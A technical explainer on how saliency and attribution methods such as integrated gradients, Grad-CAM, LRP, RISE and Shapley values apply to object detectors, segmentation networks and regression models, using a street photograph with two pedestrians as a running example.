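# Attribution for object detection, segmentation and regression networks: what a saliency map explains when the output is a box, a mask or a number

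## What attribution methods need and what these networks output

An attribution method takes a trained neural network and one input, and gives each pixel or region of that input a score meant to show its contribution to the network's output. The scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, which can be laid over the image. Developers use these maps to check whether a network relies on an object itself or on its usual surroundings, such as the road under a car.

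Researchers built most of these methods for image classifiers, which choose a label for a whole picture. Many networks in practical use produce other outputs. An object detector draws boxes around objects, a segmentation network labels every pixel, and a regression network estimates a quantity such as a distance or an age. Work on explaining detectors has grown quickly from a small base. In their review *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) counted 1,070 Google Scholar results from 2022 that matched both "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection", and 3,680 from 2024. They still found research on detectors scarce compared with research on classifiers.

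A saliency map can show which parts of an image a detector relied on, which the box around the object does not. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) asked whether the box makes a map redundant and answered with examples. The detectors they examined used areas outside the box, as when a tap helped to locate a sink, and relied on some parts of an object far more than on others.

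The example for all the networks is a street photograph, 416 by 416 pixels, with one pedestrian on the left and another on the right.

### Six methods on a classifier

Given the street photograph, a classifier with twenty classes computes twenty raw scores, or logits, which a final softmax step usually turns into probabilities that sum to one. To find out why the network predicted "person", a user picks the person score and applies one of the following methods to it.

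The input gradient is the simplest. In a linear model, the weight on a pixel shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated it by a linear function in the neighbourhood of the given image $I_0$. The derivative of the class score $S_c$ then plays the part of the weights:

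$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives the derivative for every pixel. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. A very small change in the colour of a bright pixel would therefore change the person score a lot.

This kind of sensitivity can miss a cause. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and $x$ gets no credit for the rise.

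Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the way instead of reading them at the end. It needs a baseline input $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information. For image networks they suggested a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, accumulates the gradient at each step, and multiplies the result by the total change in each pixel:

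$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole of the rise. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues thought this especially desirable when people use the score as a number and not just to pick the top label, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The original paper also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but others later found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts this history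 and proves uniqueness from four different sets of axioms.

Grad-CAM works inside the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each laid out over the image plane and each responding to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every position of every feature map $A^k$ in a late layer, and averaged it over the $Z$ positions to obtain one weight per feature map:

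$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The map $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps with its negative values set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added this final ReLU to keep only the evidence for the class. Negative positions probably belong to other classes, and the maps located objects less well without the ReLU. The map is coarse, 14 × 14 cells for the VGG and AlexNet classifiers, and has to be enlarged to the size of the photograph. Because the averaging gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, the formula does not separate the left pedestrian from the right one. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) showed that one of several similar objects can fade from the map.

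Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a fixed stock to hand back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the prediction $f(x)$ and required the total to stay the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. Their basic rule divides the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

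$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If a neuron with relevance 2 received contributions of 3 and −1, it passes back 3 and −1. The negative share marks evidence against the class. The rule breaks down when the denominator is zero, and practitioners use several modified versions. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that the totals match exactly only if the network's bias terms take no share. They also note that in a ReLU network the plain rule amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient, which typically gives noisy maps. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, so it suits large networks.

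The remaining two methods need no access to the network's interior. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*, covers random parts of the image and records the score each time. The map is the average of the $N$ masks $M_n$, each weighted by the score that the network gave to the image $I$ seen through it:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

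Here $\lambda$ is a pixel and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Switching pixels on and off individually would require far too many masks, and such scattered changes can disturb a network's score for reasons that have little to do with the image's content. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore drew small random grids, enlarged them smoothly to the size of the image and shifted each by a random amount. The value at a pixel is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. This description is only approximate, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, because the enlarged masks also contain values between 0 and 1.

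RISE assigns each part of the image an average score, which is not a share of the output. Suppose the person score is 0.1 with both pedestrians hidden, 0.8 with only the left one visible, 0.7 with only the right one visible, and 0.9 with both visible. If masks hide each pedestrian half the time, RISE gives the left pedestrian (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85 and the right one 0.80. A patch of empty road that has no effect on the score still gets 0.625, the average over all four cases. Only the differences between values in such a map are informative, and the values do not sum to any meaningful total.

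The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does produce shares. It requires a value function $v$, a rule that gives a number for every subset $S$ of input regions left visible. The attribution of region $i$ is the change that $i$ brings about when it joins a subset, averaged over all subsets of the other regions. In the form that Lundberg and Lee (2017) used in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, with $n$ regions in the set $F$:

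$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

For the left pedestrian, the two changes are 0.8 − 0.1 and 0.9 − 0.7, which average 0.45. The right pedestrian gets 0.35 and the patch of road gets 0. The three values sum to 0.8, which equals the score with everything visible minus the score with everything hidden, so completeness holds here too.

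Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. Fifteen regions already have 32,768 subsets, and Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact calculation at 15 or 20 inputs for most problems. Anyone who wants Shapley values for an image therefore has to group pixels into regions, sample the subsets, or both. They also have to choose whether to hide pixels by blacking them out, blurring them, or filling them in from their neighbours.

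Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the Shapley value on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, using a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller variable all along the path, while the Shapley value attributes one half to each variable. The researchers considered the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

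All these methods share the restriction that they "can only explain a scalar value in the model's output", as Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues put it. The derivative of a list of outputs is a table with one row per output, so a gradient method needs either one row or a weighted sum of rows. LRP starts from a single amount of relevance, RISE needs one weight for each mask, and the Shapley formula subtracts one number from another. This number, the target scalar, need not be a raw output of the network. The masking and Shapley methods work with any formula that combines outputs into one number, and Grad-CAM works with any such formula that is differentiable. For a classifier the choice of target rarely causes trouble, although the logit and the probability do differ. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images to maximise a class, they used the logit, because a probability can also rise when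 the scores of the other classes fall.

### Boxes, masks and quantities

A detector produces a large set of proposals, which are candidate boxes with scores, rather than a single score for "person". It then discards nearly all of the proposals. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues write a proposal as a list with three parts: four numbers for the corners of the box, an objectness score (the probability that the box holds an object of any kind), and a probability for each class. Some detectors have no objectness score in their final output.

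YOLOv3, which Redmon and Farhadi (2018) described in *YOLOv3*, produces all its boxes in one step. It lays three grids over the image, from coarse to fine, and predicts three boxes at every grid cell. For an image of 416 × 416 pixels, the grids measure 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52, according to the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), so the network predicts 10,647 boxes. When trained on the 80 classes of the COCO dataset, it outputs 85 numbers for each box: four for position and size, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. The street photograph yields more than 900,000 numbers. The number of boxes grows with resolution, and *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) gives 120,960 boxes for an image of 1024 × 1920 pixels.

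Faster R-CNN detects objects in two stages. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a first network slides over the feature maps and uses nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each position, which gives about 20,000 anchors for an image of 1000 × 600 pixels. For each anchor, it predicts a corrected box and a score for object against background. A filter reduces these boxes to about 2,000, and the few hundred highest-scoring ones go to a second stage, which assigns classes and corrects the boxes again.

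Both networks output the four box numbers in a form that must be converted to pixels. YOLOv3 predicts the width of a box as $b_w = p_w e^{t_w}$, where $p_w$ is the width of a standard box, fixed in advance, and $t_w$ is the network's raw output. If the left pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and the standard box is 30, then $t_w = \ln(40/30) \approx 0.29$. Faster R-CNN uses the same logarithmic form relative to its anchors. "The width of the box" can therefore mean either 40 or 0.29, which have different gradients.

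Many of the 10,647 boxes on the street photograph will cluster around the two pedestrians. Most detectors first drop the boxes with low confidence and then remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until each one has been kept or deleted. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two proposals for the left pedestrian might both be 40 pixels wide and 100 high, with one 10 pixels to the right of the other. They would share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU would be 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would delete the box with the lower score, while a threshold of 0.7, which Ren and colleagues chose for their first stage, would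 keep both. If NMS succeeds, one box remains for each pedestrian.

Because of this filtering, the left pedestrian has no fixed place in the detector's output, whereas a classifier's person score is in the same place for every image. In the original photograph, the surviving box may come from one grid cell. If the pedestrian's legs are covered, the surviving box may instead come from the neighbouring cell, with slightly different edges and a different score, or no box may survive. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues list this instability among their reasons for thinking that classifier methods do not transfer directly to detectors. A gradient method can still start from a number attached to the surviving box, but it gets no derivative from the decision to keep that box and delete the others.

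A segmentation network outputs one logit for each class at each pixel, so every logit has a fixed place in the output. The class with the highest logit becomes the pixel's label. With twenty classes and 416 × 416 pixels, the street photograph produces about 3.5 million logits. Any of them can be the target scalar, so a gradient method could explain the person logit at one pixel of the left pedestrian's coat. A user is more likely to ask about the whole pedestrian, who may cover 2,000 pixels, each with its own person logit and attribution map. The user then has to choose which pixels to include and how to combine them. Ordinary semantic segmentation also labels both pedestrians "person", so its output doesn't distinguish the two people. Instance segmentation gives each of them a separate mask.

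A regression network outputs a single number, so there is no question of which quantity to explain, and every method above can run on it unchanged. But that number may have no natural zero. Suppose the network estimates from the street photograph that the nearer pedestrian is 12 metres away. Bach and colleagues assumed a classifier whose output is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent, so that zero marks the point of greatest uncertainty and each pixel's share counts for or against the object. Distance has no such boundary, and an estimate of zero metres would mean a collision. The black image gives no neutral point either. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that classifiers tend to score it near zero, but a distance network need not. Letzgus and colleagues therefore advise against applying classification methods to regression unchanged. They ask for explanations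 in the unit of the prediction, here metres, relative to a reference value the user cares about, such as the 20 metres a driver had expected.

A user who points at the left pedestrian and asks "why?" may mean a class score, the edge of a box, a patch of 2,000 logits or a distance of 12 metres. The same method will return a different map for each, and the map will also change with the baseline or reference value. To interpret a map, a reader therefore needs to know which number it explains and what that number is compared against.

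## Choosing the number to be explained

Let $F(x)$ stand for everything a network outputs for an image $x$, whether that is 10,647 boxes, 3.5 million logits or one distance. The target scalar is a function $T$ that turns this output into a single number. The attribution method then explains

$$g(x) = T(F(x))$$

and not $F(x)$ itself. In RISE, $g$ supplies the weight of each mask. In a Shapley calculation, $v(S)$ is the value of $g$ on an image that shows only the regions in $S$. A gradient method applies the chain rule, with $k$ running over all the outputs:

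$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial T}{\partial F_k}\,\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The factors $\partial T/\partial F_k$ determine how much each output counts. If $T$ is a single logit, that logit has a factor of 1 and the others have a factor of 0. For a nonlinear target such as a probability, the factors vary from image to image.

The usual choices answer different questions about the street photograph, which the table calls $x^*$:

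| Target scalar | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One logit | $z_c$ | What raises or lowers the raw score for "person"? |
| One probability | $p_c$ | What makes "person" more or less likely than the other classes? |
| Sum over a set $M$ of output pixels | $\sum_{(i,j)\in M} z^c_{ij}$ | What raises or lowers the person score over this patch as a whole? |
| One coordinate | $b_{\text{left}}$ | What moves the left edge of this box to the right or to the left? |
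| Similarity to the original output | $s(F(x), F(x^*))$ | What must stay visible for the network to give much the same output? |

*Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) introduced the sum over a set of pixels, which can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) allowed the number to be any differentiable attribute of one predicted box, including its class score and each of its coordinates. For detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues used a similarity called the match score, which combines the overlap of two boxes with the agreement of their class scores.

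Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, observed that changing the score being explained, or the layer of the network, changed the map even within a single Grad-CAM-type method. The network they studied locates the tips of cracks in metal. They mainly explained the mean logit over the whole output, which differs from the sum only by a constant factor.

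The user also has to choose a class, and when the prediction is wrong, this choice determines whether the map shows evidence for the predicted class or the true one. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes a classifier that mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead", the predicted class, highlighted the shark's tail, while the maps for correctly recognised sharks covered the whole body. This could lead a developer to suspect that the tail caused the mistake. Many earlier evaluations used the true label as the target, which in this case would have shown the evidence for a tiger shark and left the error unexplained.

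### Sums and cancellation

Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear in the target. If the target is $\alpha f_1 + \beta f_2$, its map is $\alpha$ times the map for $f_1$ plus $\beta$ times the map for $f_2$. For gradients this is a rule of calculus. Sundararajan and colleagues made linearity an axiom because they wanted attributions to preserve any linearity within the network. Linearity is also one of the four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value. RISE is also linear, because its map is an average of masks weighted by the score.

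Linearity makes the map for a sum easy to compute, but opposite contributions cancel. Let $a$ and $b$ be the brightness of two regions of the photograph, and let the person logits at two output pixels be

$$f_1 = 2a - b, \qquad f_2 = 3b - 2a$$

At $a = b = 1$, with a baseline of 0, both logits equal 1. The functions are linear, so gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all attribute $(2, -1)$ to $(a, b)$ for $f_1$ and $(-2, 3)$ for $f_2$. The sum of the logits is $2b$, so its map is $(0, 2)$.

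The zero for $a$ is correct for the sum, which does not depend on $a$. But setting $a$ to 0 lowers $f_1$ from 1 to −1 and raises $f_2$ from 1 to 3. In a two-class network that labels a pixel "person" whenever its logit is above zero, the first pixel loses its label. The same could happen across the 2,000 pixels of the left pedestrian. A region that raises the person logits along one side of the body and lowers them along the other would shift the outline of the mask, yet it would get almost no attribution from the sum.

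Adding the absolute values of the two maps gives $(4, 4)$, which shows that both inputs matter, but it loses the direction of each effect, and its total of 8 no longer matches the output of 2. Another option is to change the target to the difference $f_1 - f_2$, which equals $4a - 4b$. Its map, $(4, -4)$, explains why the network favours one pixel over the other.

Grad-CAM is additive until its final ReLU. Its weights are averages of gradients, so the weighted sum of feature maps for $f_1 + f_2$ is the sum of those for $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the two maps above were Grad-CAM maps before the ReLU, the ReLU would turn them into $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, which add up to $(2, 3)$. Adding the logits before running Grad-CAM would instead give $(0, 2)$.

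Cai gives a theoretical reason for putting the ReLU last. If a linear function approximates the part of the network after the chosen layer, the Shapley value of each position in the feature maps is the gradient times the activation, summed over the feature maps. A ReLU after the summation then keeps exactly the positions with a positive Shapley value. Some variants of Grad-CAM apply a ReLU earlier, to the gradients or to the individual products, and so drop negative terms that belong in the total. Cai still regards the map before the final ReLU as the actual explanation, because some areas count against the prediction.

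Most users also rescale each finished map, typically so that its values run from 0 to 1, as Talies and colleagues did. Dividing each map by its largest value turns $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so effects of 2 and 3 look equally strong. A target that the image hardly affects, with a map of $(0.002, 0)$, would also become $(1, 0)$. Equally bright spots in the maps for a box's left edge and its class score may therefore represent effects of different sizes.

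Zhao and Chan made one map for a whole detection by combining five maps, one for the class score and four for the box coordinates. They took the largest value at each position, so values from different maps do not cancel. For example, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ give $(2, 3)$. However, the combined map summarizes five explanations, and its values do not divide any single output among the positions.

### Logit or probability

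Logits and the probabilities computed from them rank the classes in the same order, but their saliency maps can be quite different. Suppose a bicycle stands next to the left pedestrian, and the network has two classes, with a logit of 2 for "person" and 1 for "bicycle", so the probability of "person" is 0.73. Masking the bicycle lowers the bicycle logit to −1 and leaves the person logit at 2, which raises the probability of "person" to 0.95. A masking method therefore assigns the bicycle no importance if it explains the person logit, but counts the bicycle against "person" if it explains the probability.

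The derivative of the probability shows why. For a softmax over several classes, it is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

Each term compares the chosen class with a rival, and more probable rivals get more weight. Cai proved that the Grad-CAM map for the probability, before the ReLU, is also a weighted sum of differences between the logit map of the chosen class and those of its rivals. In an image with a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not because the subtraction removed what the two classes had in common.

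Another weakness of logits is that adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies with the image. A network could add the overall brightness of the photograph to each of its twenty logits without changing its predictions or training loss, but every logit map would then show brightness as a cause. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concluded from this that individual logits are "meaningless on their own", and asked why their gradients nevertheless look so orderly in practice. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, showed that two training runs could produce networks with identical outputs around an image but very different logit maps, though they did not measure how often this happens.

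The probability has its own problem because it flattens out as it approaches 1. With two classes, its derivative with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which equals 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.0001 at 0.9999. Cai found a case in which a classifier predicted "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The probability map failed to highlight the animal, while the logit map highlighted it correctly. Rescaling can brighten a faint map, but it cannot recover values lost to rounding. Detectors that use a separate sigmoid for each class, instead of a softmax over all classes, avoid the influence of rival classes, but their probabilities still flatten out near 1.

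Researchers have proposed several targets between the two:

- Lerma and Lucas tried the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$. On a single image this is the same factor everywhere, so a rescaled Grad-CAM map should hardly change, and they saw barely any difference. The logarithm did make a difference for a method that collects gradients over a series of images, where the factor varies. Near a probability of 1, this target flattens too.
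- Cai added the logit to the logarithm of the probability, $z_c + \ln p_c$. This target correctly highlighted the axolotl and also left out the boxer. But it still contains a bare logit, so a term common to all the logits still shows up in the map.
- The log-odds, $\ln\big(p_c/(1-p_c)\big)$, cancel any common term, and their derivative with respect to $z_c$ is 1 at every level of confidence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends them for a different task, tracing a language model's output to its training examples. The guarantee covers only the gradient at the logits, and the gradient can still shrink further back in the network.

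Experiments have not settled whether to explain logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas suggested logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, which suffer from vanishing gradients, and probabilities for integrated gradients, which also collects gradients from points on the path where the probability is still changing. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse: Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and integration methods with logits, while plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. According to the same paper, it is often unclear which of the two an attribution method explains. Until someone reconciles these results, the user's question is the better guide. For example, "Why a person rather than a bicycle?" calls for a target that includes the bicycle, such as the probability or the log-odds.

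### Steps that select an output

Gradient methods don't work on some natural targets, such as the number of pixels that a segmentation network labels "person". A very small change in the photograph shifts the logits slightly but normally leaves the class with the highest logit (the argmax) unchanged at every pixel, so the derivative of the count is zero almost everywhere. Confidence thresholds and NMS block gradients in the same way.

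Masking and Shapley methods can use such a target because they make large changes to the image. If covering the pedestrian's legs reduces the count from 2,000 pixels to 1,400, the method measures a loss of 600. A threshold can still distort the shares. Suppose the detector gives the left pedestrian a score of 0.95 and reports only boxes that score above 0.5. Covering the torso lowers the score by 0.4, covering a shoe lowers it by 0.1, and covering both lowers it by 0.5, to 0.45. If the target is the score, the Shapley values are 0.4 for the torso and 0.1 for the shoe. If the target is 1 when the detector reports the pedestrian and 0 otherwise, only covering both parts changes it, so the torso and the shoe each get 0.5. The number before the threshold is usually the better target, unless the user wants to understand the threshold itself.

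Large changes raise another difficulty for detectors, because a detected object has no fixed place in the output. Petsiuk and colleagues separate two decisions here: how to measure the change in the output, and where to measure it, meaning on which of the many proposals. A user can follow a fixed index and read the same grid cell on every changed image. Or the user can re-match, which means searching all the proposals for each changed image and taking the one most similar to the original detection:

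$$T_{\text{fixed}}(x) = \text{score of proposal } k \text{ on } x, \qquad T_{\text{match}}(x) = \max_j\, s(d^*, d_j(x))$$

Here $k$ is the index of the original detection $d^*$, and $d_j(x)$ is proposal $j$ on the changed image.

Suppose the box around the left pedestrian comes from cell A, with a score of 0.9. When a mask covers the legs, the score from cell A drops to 0.2, but the neighbouring cell B now produces a box with a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.9 with the original box. With a fixed index, covering the legs lowers the value by 0.7. With re-matching, using score times IoU as the similarity, the value falls only from 0.9 to 0.72. Re-matching is nearer to what most users want to know, because it explains what the detector needs to find the pedestrian, while the fixed index explains why cell A in particular produced a box.

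Re-matching can go wrong when objects overlap. If the other pedestrian stood close behind the left one, their box might have a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.4 with the original box. The target would then still be 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 after a mask had hidden the left pedestrian completely, because it would be computed from the other pedestrian's box.

Keeping a fixed proposal index and selecting the best-matching proposal again for each input usually give the same plain gradient, provided both use the same quantity from the box. A very small change to the input does not alter which proposal matches best, and the derivative of a maximum is the derivative of its largest member. The two approaches can differ for integrated gradients, whose path runs from a black image to the photograph, because a fixed index follows one cell's proposal along the whole path, even where another cell has the better box.

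Re-matching can also be used to study an object that the detector missed. The user draws a box and names a class, and the method measures how close any proposal comes to it. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods cannot do this, because there is no detection to start from. A gradient method could start from the nearest proposal that the filter discarded, but finding that proposal also requires matching.

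In semantic segmentation the position of each logit is fixed, but the same problem arises if the set of output pixels is redefined from the predicted mask each time the image changes. Say the left pedestrian's 2,000 pixels have a mean person logit of 3, and covering the legs turns 500 of them into "road". The mean over the remaining 1,500 pixels may stay at 3 or rise, because the pixels with the lowest person logits have dropped out. To capture the loss, the user has to average over the original 2,000 pixels for every changed image.

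### Numbers without a favoured direction

A higher class score means more evidence for the class. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) relies on this in studying networks that find blood vessels in medical scans. It interprets a positive gradient of the logit as influence towards "vessel" and a negative one as influence towards "background". A user who wants to know why the network predicted "vessel" can start with the positive part, which a final ReLU isolates.

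Image regions can move a box coordinate in either direction. If the left edge of a box is predicted at pixel 100, some regions pull it to the right and others to the left, and the prediction is where these influences balance. A ReLU that keeps only the influences that raise the coordinate shows what stops the edge from lying further left, but omits what stops it from lying further right.

Whether a ReLU keeps a region depends on how the detector encodes its boxes. Suppose two regions have attributions of $(2, -1)$ for the position of the left edge, measured from the left border of the photograph. After a ReLU, the map is $(2, 0)$. Another detector might output the distance from a fixed point inside the box to its left edge. This distance grows when the edge moves left, so the same influences now have attributions of $(-2, 1)$, and the ReLU leaves $(0, 1)$. The two maps explain the same edge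 but have no region in common. Zhao and Chan's examples include FCOS, a detector that uses distances of this kind, and they note that the regions highlighted for its coordinates are those that matter for making the box larger. These maps omit regions that make the box smaller.

The same applies to the estimate of 12 metres for the nearer pedestrian. A ReLU keeps only what makes the pedestrian seem further away, but a driver who expected 20 metres wants to know what makes the pedestrian seem so close. The simplest remedy is to leave out the ReLU and show positive and negative values in two colours. If the software always applies a ReLU, the user can run the method once with $T$ and once with $-T$ to get both halves. Absolute values would show every region that matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the estimate.

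A similarity to the original output does have a favoured direction, because any departure from the original lowers it. However, it suits gradient methods badly, because it is at its maximum on the unchanged photograph, and a smooth function has a gradient of zero at its maximum. For example, the negative squared difference $-(b_{\text{left}} - 100)^2$ has a gradient of zero when the edge is at 100, whatever the image contains. Talies and colleagues used only the mean logit for their gradient methods, and mention the Dice score, a measure of overlap between two masks, only as an option for methods that work without gradients. A similarity works well when large masks cover parts of the image, but it barely distinguishes between directions of change. If covering a region moves the left edge of a 40-pixel-wide box by 10 pixels, the IoU with the original box falls to 0.75 when the edge moves inwards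 and to 0.80 when it moves outwards.

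## Explaining a predicted quantity against a reference value

A distance network returns one number for the street photograph, 12 metres to the nearer pedestrian, so the user doesn't have to choose a target scalar. But "Why 12 metres?" is still an incomplete question, because a driver who expected 5 metres needs a different answer from one who expected 20. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the question should include the expected number, called the reference value $\tilde y$.

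Their argument begins with a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If $\tilde x$ is an input at which the model outputs zero, the same model can take the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

The bias no longer appears, and each term is the contribution of one input. That contribution depends on how far the input is from its value in $\tilde x$, so the attribution explains a difference between two points, even when the second point is not stated.

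For a classifier, the reference point usually lies on the decision boundary. A network that predicts a distance, a price or an age has no such boundary, and nothing in it makes zero metres a better reference than any other distance. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that the user has to supply the reference value.

They add a requirement about units. The logit of a classifier means little to most people, so its attributions mostly serve as a picture. Metres and dollars do mean something, and a user can put attributions in metres to work if they add up:

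$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - \tilde y$$

If the network predicts 12 metres and the driver expected 20, the attributions must sum to −8 metres. The position of the pedestrian's feet might account for −5 metres, their height in the picture for −4 and the haze for +1. This is the completeness property, with the reference value replacing the output at a baseline. Plain gradients do not satisfy it. Multiplying any map by a suitable factor will give the right total, but Letzgus and colleagues point out that the rescaled scores are unlikely to be the true contributions. The attributions are in metres only if the network is trained to predict metres. If it predicts the logarithm of the distance, they sum to ln 12 − ln 20, about −0.51, which is of little use to a driver.

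### Two bidders and a base price

Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the role of the reference value with an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. Two people bid 1,100 and 900, so the price is 1,100. If a missing bid counts as 0, the higher bidder raises the price by 1,100 when bidding alone and by 200 when joining the other, which averages to a Shapley value of 650. The lower bidder raises it by 900 alone and by nothing when joining the other, which averages to 450. Both get substantial credit because either bid alone would have kept the price well above zero.

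Now suppose the seller refuses to sell for less than 1,000 and wants to know who is responsible for the extra 100. The function to explain is max(0, price − 1000). It equals 100 whenever the higher bid is present and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values are 100 and 0. The lower bidder would not have paid 1,000 and gets no credit for the extra 100.

The seller could also treat this as classification and explain the decision "price above 1,000", but that explanation might not divide up the actual profit. The classifier could be using the price $P$ or any other function that exceeds 1,000 exactly when $P$ does, such as $P^2/1000$ or $1000 + \tanh(P - 1000)$. At a price of 1,100, these three exceed 1,000 by 100, 210 and 1, and only the first is the seller's profit.

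### Why subtracting the reference is not enough

The obvious way to include a reference is to explain $g(x) = f(x) - \tilde y$. This leaves most maps as they were. A Shapley value is an average of differences, and the constant drops out of every one:

$$\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - \tilde y\big] - \big[v(S) - \tilde y\big] = v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$$

Without the clipping at zero, the bidders in the auction still get 650 and 450. These values sum to 1,100 because $g$ rises from −1,000 with no bids to 100 with both. The derivative of a constant is zero, so subtracting one does not change gradients or integrated gradients. In a RISE map, the subtraction lowers every pixel by the same amount, so the differences between pixels stay the same. In LRP, it only changes the bias of the last layer, and biases usually count as an unexplained remainder, so the pixels keep essentially the same relevance.

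One remedy is to choose a new baseline input at which the network's output equals the reference, but many inputs qualify. Bids of 1,000 and 1,000 give a price of 1,000, and Shapley values computed from this baseline are 100 and 0. Bids of 0 and 1,000 also give a price of 1,000, but the values become 150 and −50, because replacing the lower bidder's baseline bid of 1,000 with the actual 900 can now lower the price. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over a set of such baselines, which reduces the arbitrariness without removing it and multiplies the computation. Images add a further problem, because a second street photograph with an estimate of 20 metres might contain a parked car that the first one lacks, and the car would appear in the map.

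A good baseline may be easy to identify when the inputs have a clear meaning. For example, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares a patient's predicted risk with a reference value, the risk the model predicts for an imaginary average healthy patient.

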